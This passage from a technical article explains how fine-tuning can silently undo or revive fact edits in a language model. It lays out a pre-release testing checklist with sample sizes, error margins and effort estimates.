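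These losses can make a developer's records false. Suppose a firm teaches its model that Ingrid Dahl heads the Oslo office, and its list of taught facts shows that the model answered correctly in a March test. In April, the firm fine-tunes the model on customer conversations that never mention Oslo, and the model starts to give another name. The list still shows the March result, so if the product skips the web search for every fact on the list, it will give the wrong name.

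A record that an edit failed can also become false. Cheng and colleagues found edits that did not work at first but appeared after fine-tuning, usually when the new answer was a common word such as "French".

### A check before each release

A developer can look for these problems in the following order:

1. **Test the changed facts.** Ask about each one in several wordings, and ask the model to judge both the old answer and the new one. Include facts from earlier updates, since the latest training may have removed them.
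2. **Test untouched facts.** Take a random sample from each task and add questions that resemble the new facts, because Kaplan and colleagues found the most forgetting there. Report accuracy and confidence separately from the results for changed facts.
3. **Test unanswerable questions.** Use false premises, invented names and real facts that are too obscure for the model. Compare the refusal rate with the rate on answerable questions, so that a general rise in refusals doesn't pass for better judgement.
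4. **Compare the versions where only one is right.** On these contrast sets, check whether confidence rose for the facts the new version gained and fell for the ones it lost.
5. **Refit the thresholds** for each task on separate questions, and update the rules for searching and for calling a person. Correct the stated cutoff at the same time.
6. **Keep the old version available**, together with its own thresholds and instructions. The old model with the new thresholds would be a combination that nobody had tested.

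Refitting can hide a loss of discrimination, so the developer should check for one before refitting, while it can still reject the update.

For a product with ten tasks, a reasonable starting point is about 6,000 labelled questions:

| Purpose | Per task | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Untouched facts | 200 | 2,000 |
| Unanswerable questions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Refitting thresholds | 200 | 2,000 |
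| Total | 600 | 6,000 |

The use of 200 questions to set thresholds follows Shihab and colleagues. The other sample sizes balance precision against the effort of running more questions. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 questions and 5.5 points with 200, so the test would catch only large losses within a single task. Over all 2,000 untouched facts, the margin is less than 2 points.

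Contrast sets need the most questions. Between two of Wang and colleagues' Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, the model lost the answers to 4.6% of the questions. At that rate, the new version would lose about 90 of 2,000 untouched facts. That is enough for a rough estimate of whether the model's confidence fell when it lost the answers, but it leaves only nine per task. The developer would need about 20,000 questions to get 90 in every task.

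Writing and checking 6,000 questions would take 200 hours at two minutes each. Most of that work is done once, because later releases can reuse the questions as long as the questions are kept out of training and someone corrects the answers that have changed. Each new set of 1,000 changed facts would take about 33 hours, which is manageable for a monthly release but not for several releases a day. Developers who update a product that often would have to run the stored questions automatically and add new ones when they can.

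Frequent releases can also let small losses add up unnoticed if each version is compared only with the previous one. If every daily update lowered accuracy on untouched facts by 0.2 points, a test with a margin of nearly 2 points would miss each loss, but after 30 days the total would be 6 points. The developer can catch this by also comparing each new version with one from a month earlier.
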